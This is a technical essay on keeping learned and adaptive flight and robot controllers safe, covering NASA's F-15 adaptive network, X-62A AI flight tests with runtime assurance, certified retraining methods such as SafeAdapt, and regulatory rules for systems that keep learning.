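The F-15's system used adaptive control, not reinforcement learning. It had no reward, no repeated attempts at a task and no estimate of future consequences. A conventional controller calculated how to move the control surfaces, and a reference model specified how a healthy aircraft should respond to the stick. When the real response differed, the network added a correction. The network only multiplied each input by a weight and added the results, and the one for pitch had seven weights.

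Every 0.0125 seconds, each weight w changed by

Δw = −G (e·b + L·|e|·w) Δt,

where e is the error signal, b is the input for that weight, and G sets the speed of learning. The term with L pulls the weight back toward zero. To keep the network from reacting to small errors, engineers gave it a dead zone, a range of errors that it ignored. They also capped the size of each weight.

In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. But a bounded error can still be large enough to overload the airframe, so the proof did not show that the aircraft was safe.

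### A locked tail surface

In 2006, NASA let the network learn in flight while the aircraft's control system simulated failures. In one test, the control system locked the left stabilator, one of the two horizontal tail surfaces, at 0, −2 or −4 degrees from its normal position. Pulling the stick then produced half the expected pitching force and made the aircraft roll.

Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. With no failure, both gave a 2 for precise tracking. With the failure, their ratings were:

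| Stabilator position | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement from the network, partly because the pilots adapted too. Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 without the network, and the pilot had unconsciously started moving the stick diagonally to cancel the roll, which left less for the network to correct.

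In the two flights with a rating of 7, the network made the aircraft harder to fly. Pilot B experienced pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses to them keep the oscillation going. The engineers traced the problem to one of the network's weights, which fed the rolling motion into the pitch control. In their model, increasing a second weight restored a normal roll response. The network had not increased that weight in flight because the roll errors, even during the oscillation, stayed inside the dead zone, which was meant to keep the network from learning too much.

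### A less stable aircraft

The second failure involved the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings. By changing how they responded to the angle of attack (the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air), engineers made the aircraft less stable in pitch. They then measured how far the strength of the controller's response could fall before the aircraft became unstable. Converted from decibels, Bosworth's figures are:

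| Canard setting (1 is normal) | Margin, network off | Margin, network on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | Not yet flown |

The network clearly helped here, but its weights kept changing when the pilot repeated the last test maneuver, and one reached its limit. Bosworth warned that further learning could strengthen the controller's response until it interacted badly with vibrations in the aircraft's structure. The network had no measurement of its stability margin, so it would respond only once oscillations began.

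The standard calculation of a stability margin assumes a fixed controller, but the network's weights kept changing, so Bosworth used their average values during the maneuver, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. Checks at other moments suggested that the approximation was reasonable. Still, each margin in the right-hand column was calculated for one set of weights and may not hold for the weights the network would learn next.

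### Limiting the network's authority

The main flight controls ran on four redundant channels, but the network ran on a single processor. Larson and colleagues were most concerned about a "hardover", a faulty command that quickly moves a control surface to an extreme position and holds it there.

Their first safeguard was a list of limits on quantities such as speed, altitude, angle of attack and acceleration. If the aircraft exceeded any limit, a monitor switched it to conventional control. In simulation, the switch sometimes came too late or not at all. After a pitch hardover, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g (six times the acceleration of gravity), but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. After a roll hardover, the monitor did not disengage the network because the sideways acceleration, though unacceptable, never reached the limit.

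The engineers therefore added a "floating limiter", a moving band around the network's command. The command can change quickly within the band, but the band drifts slowly. If a command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge, where the limiter slows it and stops the learning. If the command stays there for a set time (a tenth of a second for pitch), the system returns to conventional control. In the simulated pitch hardover, this kept the peak to about 2.3 g.

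To test the limiter, the team simulated demanding maneuvers and inserted one hardover per run, half a second later each time, so a 20-second maneuver required 40 runs. The forces had to stay below 80% of the airframe's design limit to leave room for errors in the model of those forces and for uncertainty about the adaptive algorithm. The team also tested the software against written requirements, on the real hardware and with pilots in a simulator. Larson and colleagues describe the process as thorough but not overly time-consuming.

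This was a sensible way to avoid checking every combination of weights, but it tested the system rather than proving it safe, and it concentrated on sudden failures. Bosworth's slides *F-15 IFCS* report that only very aggressive pilot inputs caused safety disengagements in flight, so the limits apparently did not react to the roll oscillation. The slides also report that the real aircraft was more stable than the aerodynamic model predicted. That error made the simulated failure milder than planned, but an error in the other direction would have been dangerous.

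### Learned agents in a modified F-16

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental control systems. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, AI agents flew it in 12 flight tests from December 1 to 16, 2022. The laboratory's own agents fought simulated opponents beyond visual range. Agents from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, practiced dogfighting against computer-generated opponents. *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air* (2023), a company release reposted by ASDNews, puts the total flight time at over 17 hours.

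Four organizations supplied the ACE agents, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). One was Shield AI, whose *Autonomy for the World* (2025) describes "extensive reinforcement learning (RL) training." The official accounts do not explain how the others trained theirs.

Engineers could switch agents on board in minutes. An official from the laboratory's program said his team could also update its agents with flight data and fly them again within hours, "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues". He credited the aircraft's safety-trip system. DARPA reported no major problems. It did report some differences from the simulations but didn't describe those differences.

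In September 2023, an ACE agent fought a human pilot in another F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That figure doesn't measure how often the policies changed, because a network's weights are data, not lines of code, and the announcement does not separate the agents from the software around them.

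The safety trips stayed the same. The Air Current reports that they monitor more than 200 limits and date from the late 1990s. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The pilot can also disconnect the controller at any time. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip the aircraft still seems to be in trouble at first, then slowly recovers.

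### How runtime assurance works

This design is generally called runtime assurance, and it can also protect an aircraft from a human pilot's errors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out in an F-16 in 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled it level, pulled up and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

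In its more general form, runtime assurance works as follows:

1. An unverified controller, such as a learned policy, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to. It then simulates a verified backup maneuver from that state.
3. If the backup would stay within every limit and end in a condition it can maintain, such as a level turn, the monitor allows the command.
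4. Otherwise, the backup takes over.
5. The first controller gets control back when its commands are safe again, or when a stricter release condition holds.

The X-62A's trips, as described publicly, use fixed limits instead of simulated recoveries, and they hand control to a person at the end.

Let R be the set of states from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe. The monitor allows a command only if the next state would also be in R. Otherwise the backup acts, and by the definition of R it keeps the aircraft in R. So an aircraft that starts in R never leaves it. As with a violation-budget shield, engineers can replace the policy without repeating the proof, because the proof doesn't depend on how the policy chooses commands.

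Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, go further and use checks during operation instead of a prior proof for the backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands still kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding.

Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the first controller, which is reasonable because the accident rate depends partly on how often the backup has to act. Suppose the backup fails once in every 10,000 times it acts. A policy that triggers it once in ten flights would lead to one accident per 100,000 flights. A new policy that triggers it ten times per flight would lead to one per 1,000. The proof still holds when the policy changes, but if its assumptions sometimes fail, the actual risk can rise a hundredfold.

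### What a recovery depends on

Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 meters per second toward an altitude floor. The backup takes half a second to act and then reduces the rate of descent by 20 meters per second every second. The aircraft loses 50 meters during the delay and 100²/(2 × 20) = 250 meters during the recovery, so the monitor must act 300 meters above the floor. Three kinds of error would make that too late:

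| Error | Height needed | Height available | Lowest point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 300 m | 300 m | At the floor |
| Dynamics: the descent slows by only 15 m/s each second | 383 m | 300 m | 83 m below the floor |
| Sensor: the altimeter reads 50 m too high | 300 m | 250 m | 50 m below the floor |
| Time: the backup takes 1.5 seconds to act | 400 m | 300 m | 100 m below the floor |

Engineers can allow for such errors by setting the floor well above the ground. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) explain that the X-62A's test system confines experiments to a small part of what an F-16 can do, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. They outline a hypothetical test in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning flies an aircraft into formation with another. A separate filter would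 prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside its permitted airspace, with the safety trips as a second layer of protection and the pilot as the last.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a similar combination in a simulated X-62A, again with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. A different filter, Guardrails, has flown on the real aircraft, but with a human pilot in place of a learned policy. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested it in 14 scenarios over five flights in September 2024, with the pilot deliberately trying to break the limits (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026).

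Their filter blends the two controllers instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is the smallest safety margin along the simulated backup path, which is a level 180-degree turn, and β sets how late the filter intervenes. Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. When h reaches 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control.

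In the published results, the aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace, but it exceeded the 4 g acceleration limit by fractions of a g. Its real response to an acceleration command was more complicated than the simple lag Singletary and colleagues had modeled. They count all the tests as successes, and an overshoot this small is hardly dangerous. Still, it shows that the formal guarantee proved for the model did not quite hold for the jet. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind.

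### Flights in 2025 and 2026

Few public sources describe the X-62A's AI flights in 2025. That May, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, noted that the aircraft's AI tests had not included real-world sensors or uncooperative opponents. By December an upgrade was under way, according to The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025). Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI* describes another project, Have Remy, in which an agent flew maneuvers to evade missiles.

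More is known about April 2026, when an agent in a project called HAVE HEAT used a real infrared sensor to find and intercept another jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights against a crewed T-38 trainer, after three months of integration and ground tests. The company does not say how many attempts failed, so these figures do not give a success rate.

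A real sensor adds a collision risk that limits on the aircraft's own motion cannot cover. An agent that misjudges the distance to its target can fly toward it without excessive acceleration or an unusual angle of attack. A collision monitor could intervene, but it would need its own reliable measurement of the other aircraft's position, because with the same faulty data it would misjudge the distance too.

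A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another developer's agent on the aircraft and tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. The official account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, does not describe the rules or report how well they worked.

### Demonstration and proof

The X-62A program demonstrated that learned agents can control a fighter jet under supervision, and that engineers can change them quickly. It made far too few flights to establish that the agents are safe. Even if all 21 ACE flights had used the same agent under comparable conditions without a serious incident, the rate of such incidents could still be as high as 13% per flight, with 95% confidence. Because the software kept changing, even that weak bound doesn't apply to any single version.

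Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disconnect the agent during the dogfights, which is encouraging. But the announcement does not give the number of automatic safety trips, so it is unclear whether the agents stayed well within the limits by themselves or often needed the protective layer to keep them there. The official accounts also contain no estimate of how often the trips might fail or act too late.

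Gray told The Air Current that every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. That judgment covers the whole test setup, including the restricted conditions and the pilot in the cockpit, so it would not apply to the same agent in an aircraft without a pilot.

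## Retraining a policy without losing its safety certificate

The F-15 and the X-62A needed fixed limits to protect the aircraft because no proof covered each new version of the software. Another option is to restrict the retraining so that a proof about the old policy also covers the new one. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) computes a range for every weight such that any combination of weights within the ranges is safe, then keeps the training inside those ranges. The method works on small grid worlds, and its guarantee covers only the task that the policy learned first.

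### How a small update breaks a proof

Suppose a policy has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and chooses the higher-scoring of two actions, A and B. In its original task, A scores w₁, B scores w₂, and B is dangerous. In a new task, A scores w₁, B scores 2w₂, and B is the right choice. With w₁ = 2.0 and w₂ = 0.8, the policy chooses A in both tasks, so it is safe in the original task but fails the new one.

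Training on the new task lowers w₁ from 2.0 to 1.4 and raises w₂ from 0.8 to 1.5. B then wins in the new task by 3.0 to 1.4, but it also wins in the original task by 1.5 to 1.4. The safety proof used the old values, so it doesn't apply to the new ones, and nothing in the new training data would reveal the problem.

Losing old abilities while learning new ones is known as catastrophic forgetting. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, measured how often it destroys verified properties. They trained 45 ACAS Xu-type networks and proved for 42 of them that the advisory is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. They then retrained these 42 on situations that call for the opposite answer, and five lost the property.

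Image classifiers lost all 50 of their verified properties after retraining on new kinds of images, whereas a network that predicts people's incomes kept all ten. Pham and Sun suggest that forgetting gets worse as the new data differ more from the old. All these networks learned from labeled examples. Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because a changed policy also visits different states.

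### Policy changes and environment changes

If only the weights change, the environment model is still right, and engineers have to check the new policy against it.

If only the environment changes, rerunning the verifier doesn't help. On the wet road, a proof that assumes B = 8 would still succeed, because neither the policy nor the model has changed.

The policy and the environment often change together, since a changed environment is a common reason for retraining. Verifying the new policy against the old model can then give false confidence. SafeAdapt and most of the methods below address changes in the policy and assume that the original environment does not change.

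### Checking again after every update

Verifying each new version of a policy can be slow. A current verifier needs at most two minutes for an ACAS Xu property, but the 2019 proof for one racing-car policy took about 90 hours. Training also makes many small updates. Anisimov and colleagues allowed up to 50,000 steps of practice for their grid worlds, during which their algorithm adjusts the weights about 7,800 times. At two minutes per check, verifying every adjustment would take about 11 days.

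Checking only the finished policy takes much less computation. But if the check fails, the training has been wasted or someone has to repair the network, which is difficult. A system that learns while it operates may already have acted on unsafe weights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) adds that the people who update a model may not have the data needed to revalidate it. For similar reasons, Delgrange considers training first and verifying later brittle when agents have to keep adapting.

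### Labels, a box and a clip

SafeAdapt instead does the verification once, before retraining starts. The frozen lake is one of its test environments, apparently without the slippery ice, because the original policies always reached the goal safely. The method has four steps:

1. Label every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state. On the standard map, eight squares border a hole: 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 13. On square 6, moving left or right is unsafe. Each of the other seven has one unsafe action and three safe ones.
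2. Train a policy for the original task, and adjust it until its preferred action is safe on all eight squares, including any that it never visits.
3. Compute a box around its weights. The box gives each weight a range, and every policy inside the box must be safe on all eight squares.
4. Train on the new task with any method that improves the weights by small steps. After each step, clip the weights, which means moving any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end.

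The box is a certified parameter region, called a Rashomon set. The method looks for the box with the largest volume, to leave as much room for learning as possible.

In the example with two weights, any box with half-widths below 0.6 is safe, because w₁ then stays above 1.4 and w₂ below it. With half-widths of 0.5, w₁ may range from 1.5 to 2.5 and w₂ from 0.3 to 1.3. Clipping the retrained weights into this box solves both tasks:

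| Version | w₁ | w₂ | Original task: A against B | New task: A against B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certified | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 to 0.8, chooses A (safe) | 2.0 to 1.6, chooses A (wrong) |
| Retrained | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 to 1.5, chooses B (dangerous) | 1.4 to 3.0, chooses B (right) |
| Retrained and clipped | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.3, chooses A (safe) | 1.5 to 2.6, chooses B (right) |

The box also excludes some good policies. The weights 3 and 2 would solve both tasks, but they lie outside it.

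### The k/(k + 1) test

SafeAdapt enlarges the box step by step, so it needs a measure of safety that changes gradually. It converts the action scores into probabilities and adds up the probabilities of the safe actions. A true-or-false test of whether the preferred action is safe would not show which way to move.

With k safe actions, a total above k/(k + 1) proves that the preferred action is safe:

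1. The k safe actions share more than k/(k + 1), so their average probability is above 1/(k + 1).
2. At least one safe action is as likely as the average, so its probability is also above 1/(k + 1).
3. All the unsafe actions together have less than 1 − k/(k + 1) = 1/(k + 1), so no single unsafe action can reach that value.
4. The most likely action is therefore safe.

A lower total is inconclusive. The appendix gives three examples with two safe actions, for which the threshold is 2/3:

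| Policy | Safe action 1 | Safe action 2 | Unsafe action | Safe total | Preferred action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | Safe |
| Q | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.61 | Unsafe |
| R | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Safe |

Q has a higher total than P, but its preferred action is unsafe. Training that merely raised the total could therefore make a policy less safe, which is why the method requires the total to stay above the threshold. (One proposition in the paper states that a lower total means the preferred action is unsafe, but these examples contradict it.)

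For simplicity, SafeAdapt uses the strictest threshold for every state. On the lake this is 3/4, because no critical square has more than three safe actions. A policy with safe preferences can still miss this threshold if its probabilities are close together. The researchers can then sharpen the probabilities, moving them further apart without changing their order.

The remaining task is to show that every policy in the box passes. Unlike in the ACAS Xu verification, the weights vary and the input is fixed at a known square. SafeAdapt uses interval bounds to compute the lowest and highest score each action could get from any weights in the box. These bounds loosen with every layer, so the certified box is smaller than it needs to be. Linear bounds could enlarge it but would require more computation.

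### Results on the frozen lake

Anisimov and colleagues trained ten policies on one arrangement of holes and retrained them on another. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary retraining and with elastic weight consolidation, a common defense against forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to a weight more heavily the more that weight mattered for the original task, but a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

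| Method | Critical squares still safe | Original task: safe episodes | Original task: goal reached | New task solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retraining | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

With no slipping or random choices, each policy always follows the same path from the start, so the 10% in the table means that one of the ten retrained policies avoided the holes. The 88% is consistent with one unsafe square out of eight. Losing the safe decision on that one square was enough to send nearly every policy into a hole, presumably because the square lay on the path.

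With only ten policies per method, the percentages for the two baselines are rough estimates. SafeAdapt's 100% follows from the proof, so it doesn't depend on the sample size. The proof guarantees safety but not success, and one of the ten SafeAdapt policies no longer reached the original goal.

### Poisoned apples and larger lakes

In the second environment, Poisoned Apple, an agent on a five-by-five grid collects good apples for a reward of 1 and should avoid poisoned ones, which carry a penalty of 1. The apples change places between tasks. Unlike in the lake environment, the policy receives no signal identifying the current task.

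All three methods kept every path in the original task safe. They differed only in states off those paths. After ordinary retraining or elastic weight consolidation, the preferred action was safe in an average of 93% of the critical states, compared with 100% for SafeAdapt. An agent that always starts in the same place would be unaffected, but one that started elsewhere might eat a poisoned apple.

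SafeAdapt matched ordinary retraining on the new task, with an average reward of 0.96, while elastic weight consolidation earned 0.86. On the original task, SafeAdapt kept the safe behavior, but its reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after ordinary retraining.

A further test used three sizes of lake with a different pattern of holes:

| Grid | Safe episodes, ordinary | Safe episodes, elastic weight consolidation | Safe episodes, SafeAdapt | New task solved by SafeAdapt |
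| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4×4 | 0% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 6×6 | 0% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 8×8 | 0% | 12% | 100% | 88% |

The safe episodes are again for the original task. Both baselines solved the new task every time, so SafeAdapt gave up a little performance on the largest grid in return for its guarantee. The loss is hard to estimate because SafeAdapt's 88% success rate fits seven successes in eight runs, but the paper reports ten runs. The researchers also used the same small network for every grid, and a larger one might have found a solution inside its box.

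These environments are so small that simpler methods should also work. After each adjustment, a program could run the network on the eight critical squares and undo the adjustment if any preferred action were unsafe. This check would take a fraction of a second. Engineers could also use the labels as a shield, so that the agent always takes the highest-scoring action without an "unsafe" label. That gives the same guarantee without restricting training.

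Anisimov and colleagues object that a shield has to run whenever the policy acts, and that it can hide forgetting instead of preventing it. This is a fair argument for building safety into the weights, but they didn't compare SafeAdapt with a shield or with repeated checks. A certified box would be most valuable when there are too many critical states to check one by one, but the current method can't handle those cases because it also has to list every critical state.

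### What the guarantee leaves out

Because the method needs a finite list, it works for policies that act on continuous speeds and distances only if engineers first divide those quantities into cells. It has other limits even on a small grid.

The labels have to be correct, and they account for only the next step. On the slippery lake described at the beginning, every action on square 6 could end in a hole. SafeAdapt assumes that each critical state has at least one safe action, so it could not certify any policy for that lake. It would also label "left" on square 10 as safe because no hole is one step away, although the move can take the robot to square 6. The researchers suggest taking the labels from a shield, which can account for more than one step. If a new hole opened in the original lake, the old labels would be wrong, and every policy in the box might send the robot into it.

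The certificate also holds only if the agent always takes its most probable action. A policy that gives safe actions a total probability of 0.76 passes the lake's test, but an agent that sampled its actions from those probabilities would choose an unsafe one 24% of the time. The certificate therefore doesn't cover an agent that is still exploring in the original environment.

The guarantee covers only the original task. In the lake experiments, the agent has to find the new lake's holes by trial and error, and the finished policy isn't certified to avoid them. The policy also receives a signal identifying the current lake. If that signal were wrong, a robot on the original lake could follow its uncertified rules for the new one.

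### A box for every task

SafeAdapt uses the certified regions that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues developed for classifiers and language models. They point out that a region containing only the current weights is always valid if the current model is acceptable, but is useless because it forbids every update. A large region can be nearly as useless if it allows only changes that don't help with the next task. Their method can therefore favor weights that mattered little for the old task, or use examples of the tasks engineers expect next.

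To protect several tasks, one can compute a region for each and keep the weights where all the regions overlap. In the two-weight example, retraining left w₁ at 1.5, the bottom of its allowed range of 1.5 to 2.5. If the second task's box allowed 1.1 to 1.9, the overlap would be 1.5 to 1.9, and w₁ could only increase. Each new task can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it, so a system that learns many tasks may eventually be unable to change its weights. Keeping some old data helps, because one can then compute a single region for all the tasks.

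Their guarantee also differs from SafeAdapt's in that it holds only with a stated probability, because it limits a model's average error on a type of data, which they estimate from a sample. SafeAdapt can avoid this uncertainty because it lists every critical state.

### Repairing a broken certificate

Pham and Sun don't confine the weights to a box. Their method, certified continual learning, tries to preserve the steps of the old proof. For a proof by bound propagation, those steps are the ranges of the network's units. If every layer still turns the ranges before it into values within the ranges after it, the proof remains valid even though the weights have changed. The method uses this in three ways:

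1. It draws a few inputs from the region that the property covers, labels them with the old network's answers, and adds them to the new training data.
2. During training, it penalizes units whose values leave their ranges.
3. After each pass through the data, it checks the ranges. If they fail, it runs the verifier again. If that fails too, it shifts the units' constant terms to bring their values back into range, and widens ranges where the property allows it.

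| Networks | Verified properties | Kept after ordinary retraining | Kept with step 1 only | Kept with all steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu type | 42 | 37 | 41 | 42 |
| Handwritten digits | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Photographs | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Income prediction | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Adding examples was nearly always enough, with only five for each ACAS Xu network and ten per property for the others. Only one network needed the repair in step 3, which reduced its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%. Adding examples alone gives no guarantee, but it takes so little effort and works so well that it makes sense to try it before anything more complicated.

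A network can keep its certificates and still lose much of its ability. In a longer test, Pham and Sun trained a network on the digits 0 and 1, proved it robust around 25 images, and retrained it four times with two new digits each time. All 25 certificates still held at the end, but the network recognized none of the digits from 2 to 7, and its overall accuracy was 34.2%. When they kept a fifth of the old training data, all the certificates again held and accuracy was 89.5%.

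Certified continual learning can handle continuous inputs, which SafeAdapt can't. But the repair may fail, and the engineers must then train a new network from scratch. The weights can also be unsafe between checks, so the system shouldn't act on them until they pass a check. Like SafeAdapt, the method preserves properties of single decisions, so it would not have prevented the ACAS Xu near-collisions.

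### Not doing worse than before

Safe policy improvement compares a new policy with the old one instead of preserving a proof. Given data collected under the old policy, it looks for a new policy that satisfies

P(new average reward ≥ old average reward − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ζ is the loss that the engineers will tolerate and δ is the allowed chance of error. A related method, High Confidence Policy Improvement, limits the chance of accepting a policy whose reward is below a fixed threshold, according to *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026).

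A direct solution needs enormous amounts of data on every action in every state. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) explains that the SPIBB algorithm needs less because it departs from the old policy only where there is enough data. Suppose an old driving policy brakes with probability 0.5, coasts with probability 0.3 and swerves with probability 0.2 in some state. The data contain 400 examples of braking, 250 of coasting and 6 of swerving, and SPIBB requires 50 examples of an action before changing its probability. It leaves swerving at 0.2 and gives the other 0.8 to whichever of braking and coasting appears to yield more reward.

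If swerving is dangerous, the new policy is just as likely to do it as the old one. To limit this risk, Galesloot and colleagues combined SPIBB with a shield computed from the same data. On four benchmarks, the combination usually prevented unsafe policies, and it improved average and worst-case reward, especially with little data.

The reward comparison applies to the new policy in the environment where the old one collected its data. It is weaker than SafeAdapt's guarantee about the original task, but it doesn't require anyone to label unsafe actions. Neither method helps if that environment has changed.

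### The case against freezing policies

All this effort raises the question of whether a verified policy should change at all after deployment. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that it usually should. They are concerned with systems that still receive a trustworthy reward signal in use and work in surroundings too complex for any policy to master in advance. They give four reasons why a fixed policy becomes outdated:

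- The system's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes.
- Outside conditions change, for example through wear or the seasons.
- People change their goals or safety rules.
- Situations arise that never occurred in training.

The main objection to letting a policy keep learning during use is that engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly and list its failures beforehand. One reply is that a fixed policy either becomes unsafe as conditions change or needs people to retrain it, which also carries risks. In a simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a fixed policy eventually failed, while one that kept learning continued to work.

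The reply is right about fixed policies, as the weak brakes on the wet road showed, but unrestricted learning isn't necessarily safer. Rewards give frequent information about ordinary performance and very little about rare accidents, and an agent may learn that an action is catastrophic only by taking it. A worn sensor can also corrupt the reward signal, as Behdin and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend continuous testing, limits on safety violations and a fallback policy, so they aren't proposing that agents learn without supervision.

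### What else an update can invalidate

In *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress that a safety claim applies to a specific policy, robot body and set of operating conditions. An update can invalidate the claim even when the robot gets better at its task. The runtime monitor's alarm threshold may not suit the new policy's behavior, or the safety filter may be unable to correct the policy's proposed actions in time. Gao and colleagues therefore want engineers to test the updated policy together with its monitor, filter and fallback.

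Apparently harmless changes around the policy can also invalidate its safety certificate. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes an update that changed the scale of a robot's action commands. Suppose a command of 1 means 2 meters per second, and engineers have proved that commands up to 0.5 are safe. If an update makes 1 mean 3 meters per second, the same limit permits 1.5 meters per second instead of 1. This can happen without any change to the weights, so a certified box would give no protection.

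The paper recommends recording the component versions each check covered, and marking a check as out of date when any of those components changes. It also recommends rerunning old test cases after every update, because average performance can improve even when the new version fails cases that the previous one handled correctly.

Going back to an earlier version is a useful precaution but may not restore safety. If someone has replaced a robot's gripper, the old software will control a different machine from the one it was tested on. Gao and colleagues add that a restarted system may keep outdated memories or safety assumptions.

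### Systems that already keep learning

Behdin and colleagues describe two commercial systems that keep learning while people use them. One is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers retrain it by reinforcement learning on users' reactions and release a new version every one and a half to two hours. It now makes 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them 28% more often.

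In 2021, the ride service Lyft introduced a system that assigns drivers to passengers and updates its estimates from the results. Before rolling it out worldwide, the company alternated between the old and new methods to compare them under real conditions. The new method earned over $30 million in additional revenue a year. Even so, its developers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

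These are good examples of useful continual learning, but they are weak evidence that it would be safe in aircraft or cars. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion. At Cursor Tab's pace, a faulty version could answer around 30 million requests before the next one replaced it, which would be unacceptable if each mistake could injure someone. A proof that took 90 hours would be at least 45 versions out of date when it was finished.

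A slower alternative is to let one copy of a network learn while another operates. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea et al., 2023) describes a prototype of this kind built for the US Navy, which hopes to track aircraft on carrier decks. The prototype classifies images and doesn't use reinforcement learning. Each network has a reserved set of weights and an active set that keeps changing. The active weights must meet the safety and performance standards before they can replace the reserved ones, and they do so only if they perform better or the reserved ones no longer meet the standards. Engineers can also require a person to approve each replacement.

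The same arrangement could combine learning with formal verification. The operating policy would stay frozen between releases, and a new version would replace it only after being proved to meet the safety constraints. The difficulty is the delay before each update. In the Navy prototype's tests on rotated images of digits, retraining helped when the images changed slowly but made no significant difference when they changed quickly. If a robot's surroundings change faster than engineers can retrain and verify its policy, the robot will need a backup that remains safe under the new conditions, or it will have to stop.

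## What regulators require of systems that keep learning

As of December 2026, no aviation, medical-device or EU rule in force requires a formal proof before a manufacturer replaces one learned policy with another. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of updates in advance. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision, but the requirements it depends on don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. US aviation officials expect manufacturers to show that each new version is safe, and they have no accepted method for software that learns in flight.

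### Learned and learning systems in aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies civil aircraft in the United States, divides AI into two classes in its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. "Learned AI" is trained before use and stays fixed in operation, like the ACAS Xu networks. "Learning AI" keeps changing in operation, like the network on NASA's F-15.

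A manufacturer of learned AI may collect data in service, retrain the system and release a new version, but must show that each version is safe. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often manufacturers can update, and it wants future methods to include proportionate ways of checking a revision. Before approval, the manufacturer must also consider every operating condition the product is likely to meet in its lifetime. If the environment later moves outside that range, the aircraft's ordinary in-service safety program has to deal with it, which is sensible but depends on someone noticing the change.

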